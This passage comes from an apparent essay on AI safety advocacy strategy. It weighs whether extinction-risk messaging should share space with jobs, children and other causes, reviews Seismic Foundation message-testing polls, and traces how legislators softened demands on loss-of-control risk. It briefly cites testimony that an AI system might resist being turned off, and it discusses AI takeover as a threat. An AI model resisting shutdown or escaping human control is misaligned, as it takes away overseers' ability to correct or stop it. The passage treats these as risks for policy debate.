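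*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* goes further and advises advocates to leave other causes alone. Its example is an astronomer who has discovered an asteroid heading for Earth but keeps posting about planning rules. Listeners would doubt the asteroid, because they would expect someone who believed in it to talk about nothing else. The comparison applies better to Soares than to a pastor. People know that clergy care about families and work, so a pastor who mentions those alongside superintelligence doesn't seem strange.

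Soares accepts allies. He and Yudkowsky met Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and he spoke at the San Francisco protest the next month. His position allows a coalition with Hawley or the unions, as long as he can still say what he thinks will happen.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 gave the blunt approach its largest audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. This reaction makes it hard to argue that extinction is too abstract to get anyone's attention. But Coxon was an insider who spoke two months after a real break-in, and Soares had been saying much the same for years with less effect.

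### What the Seismic research measured

Both Leicht's supporters and his critics can cite the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic's press release for the survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), reports that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment, but it gives no figure for extinction.

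Transformer says Seismic's 2025 poll found that existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns "across every demographic". That description seems to fit a second study better, by Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 and asked a different question, about which messages would make people likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

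The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs scored highest on average and existential risk lowest. But existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24 and fifth in some other groups, so it is an exaggeration to say it came last in "every demographic".

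Seismic told The Philadelphia Inquirer something similar, so the June survey may contain such a result too. But people can be very concerned about a risk and still rank it low, because the October method shows only which messages they preferred to others. Someone who found all 18 compelling would still have had to pick some as the worst.

Surveys that ask about the danger directly find a lot of concern:

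- Trippenbach and colleagues cite various polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. That is about the same as the share concerned about relationships in the June survey.
- Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about exactly that in the summer of 2025, though only 41% were very or extremely concerned.
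- The forum post, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, attributes a much gloomier figure to Seismic, a fall in concern about loss of control from 67% to 36% in two years. This is hard to reconcile with Trippenbach and colleagues' statement that concern was holding steady.

Wording also mattered. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. People picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. Each theme had only three messages, so a poorly worded one could also have lowered the average for existential risk, although the researchers think the theme mattered more than the style.

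Leicht can use the ranking to argue that a broad movement would drop extinction risk first, since its members care about it least. Transformer uses it to argue that a risk that ranks last needs other causes to get onto the agenda at all. Alfour could reply that people rank the risk low because so few politicians and campaigners have explained it to them. The research can't settle this, because nobody followed the respondents to see whether people who signed a petition about jobs later supported a limit on superintelligence.

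Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the score was low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and have trouble relating an AI takeover to their own lives. They acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did change opinion, but they answer that its viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. By the same reasoning, the Hugging Face break-in should have made loss of control easier to imagine, so a message test from October 2025 may understate how people would respond now.

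### Words, demands and priorities

People call three different changes dilution, and they do very different amounts of damage.

**Changing the words but keeping the demand** is the mildest form of dilution. FLI's declaration is the clearest case: it replaced human extinction with a "race to replace" people and still called for a prohibition. Hawley's office similarly promoted the testing bill as protection for civil liberties and workers, while the bill itself put loss of control first. New words can bring in allies with little sacrifice, but supporters who have never heard the original reason for a rule may not notice when an amendment makes the rule useless. For example, someone who thinks an off-switch is for faulty chatbots might not object to exempting models that companies use only internally.

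The demand can change even when the speaker describes the danger accurately. The evangelical leaders who wrote to Trump in 2025 warned of machines that nobody knows how to control, then asked for an advisory council. Jim Mitre told the Senate in writing that an AI system might resist being turned off, but none of his requests would have stopped a company from building one. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licence in 2023. By 2025 they described the danger in more detail, but they proposed a test that carried no power to refuse approval. Humans First asks for local votes on data centres, not for limits on what companies train in them.

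Pope Leo asked for less as his warnings about AI became more severe. In May 2026 he supported a slowdown, mainly for the sake of workers and human dignity. In September he spoke of AI that could destroy humanity, but the remedy he suggested was a meeting. Hinton, by contrast, warned of loss of control that month and said that development had to slow down.

**A change of priority** happens when legislators or officials bargain over what can pass. They can still believe in the risk of loss of control while putting it off to advance something easier. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved Hawley's bill on companion chatbots 22–0, while his testing bill remained in another committee. Cruz's draft with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune deals with biological and nuclear threats. Trump's order on model testing ended up as a voluntary check for cyber abilities.

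These cases look like the outcome Leicht feared, but no outside messenger in them agreed to trade away the issue of loss of control. Senators and officials set the priorities. McCoy would say they chose those priorities because too few voters were pressing them about loss of control. The break-in did make it a higher priority for some of them, including Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the sponsors of the kill switch bill.

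A harder test will come if Congress offers age checks, labels on AI-generated content and protection for workers in exchange for support for overriding state AI laws. Most of the unions and family groups that endorsed FLI's declaration would get something they had campaigned for. They might well accept the deal, since none had promised to put the prohibition on superintelligence ahead of their members' concerns.
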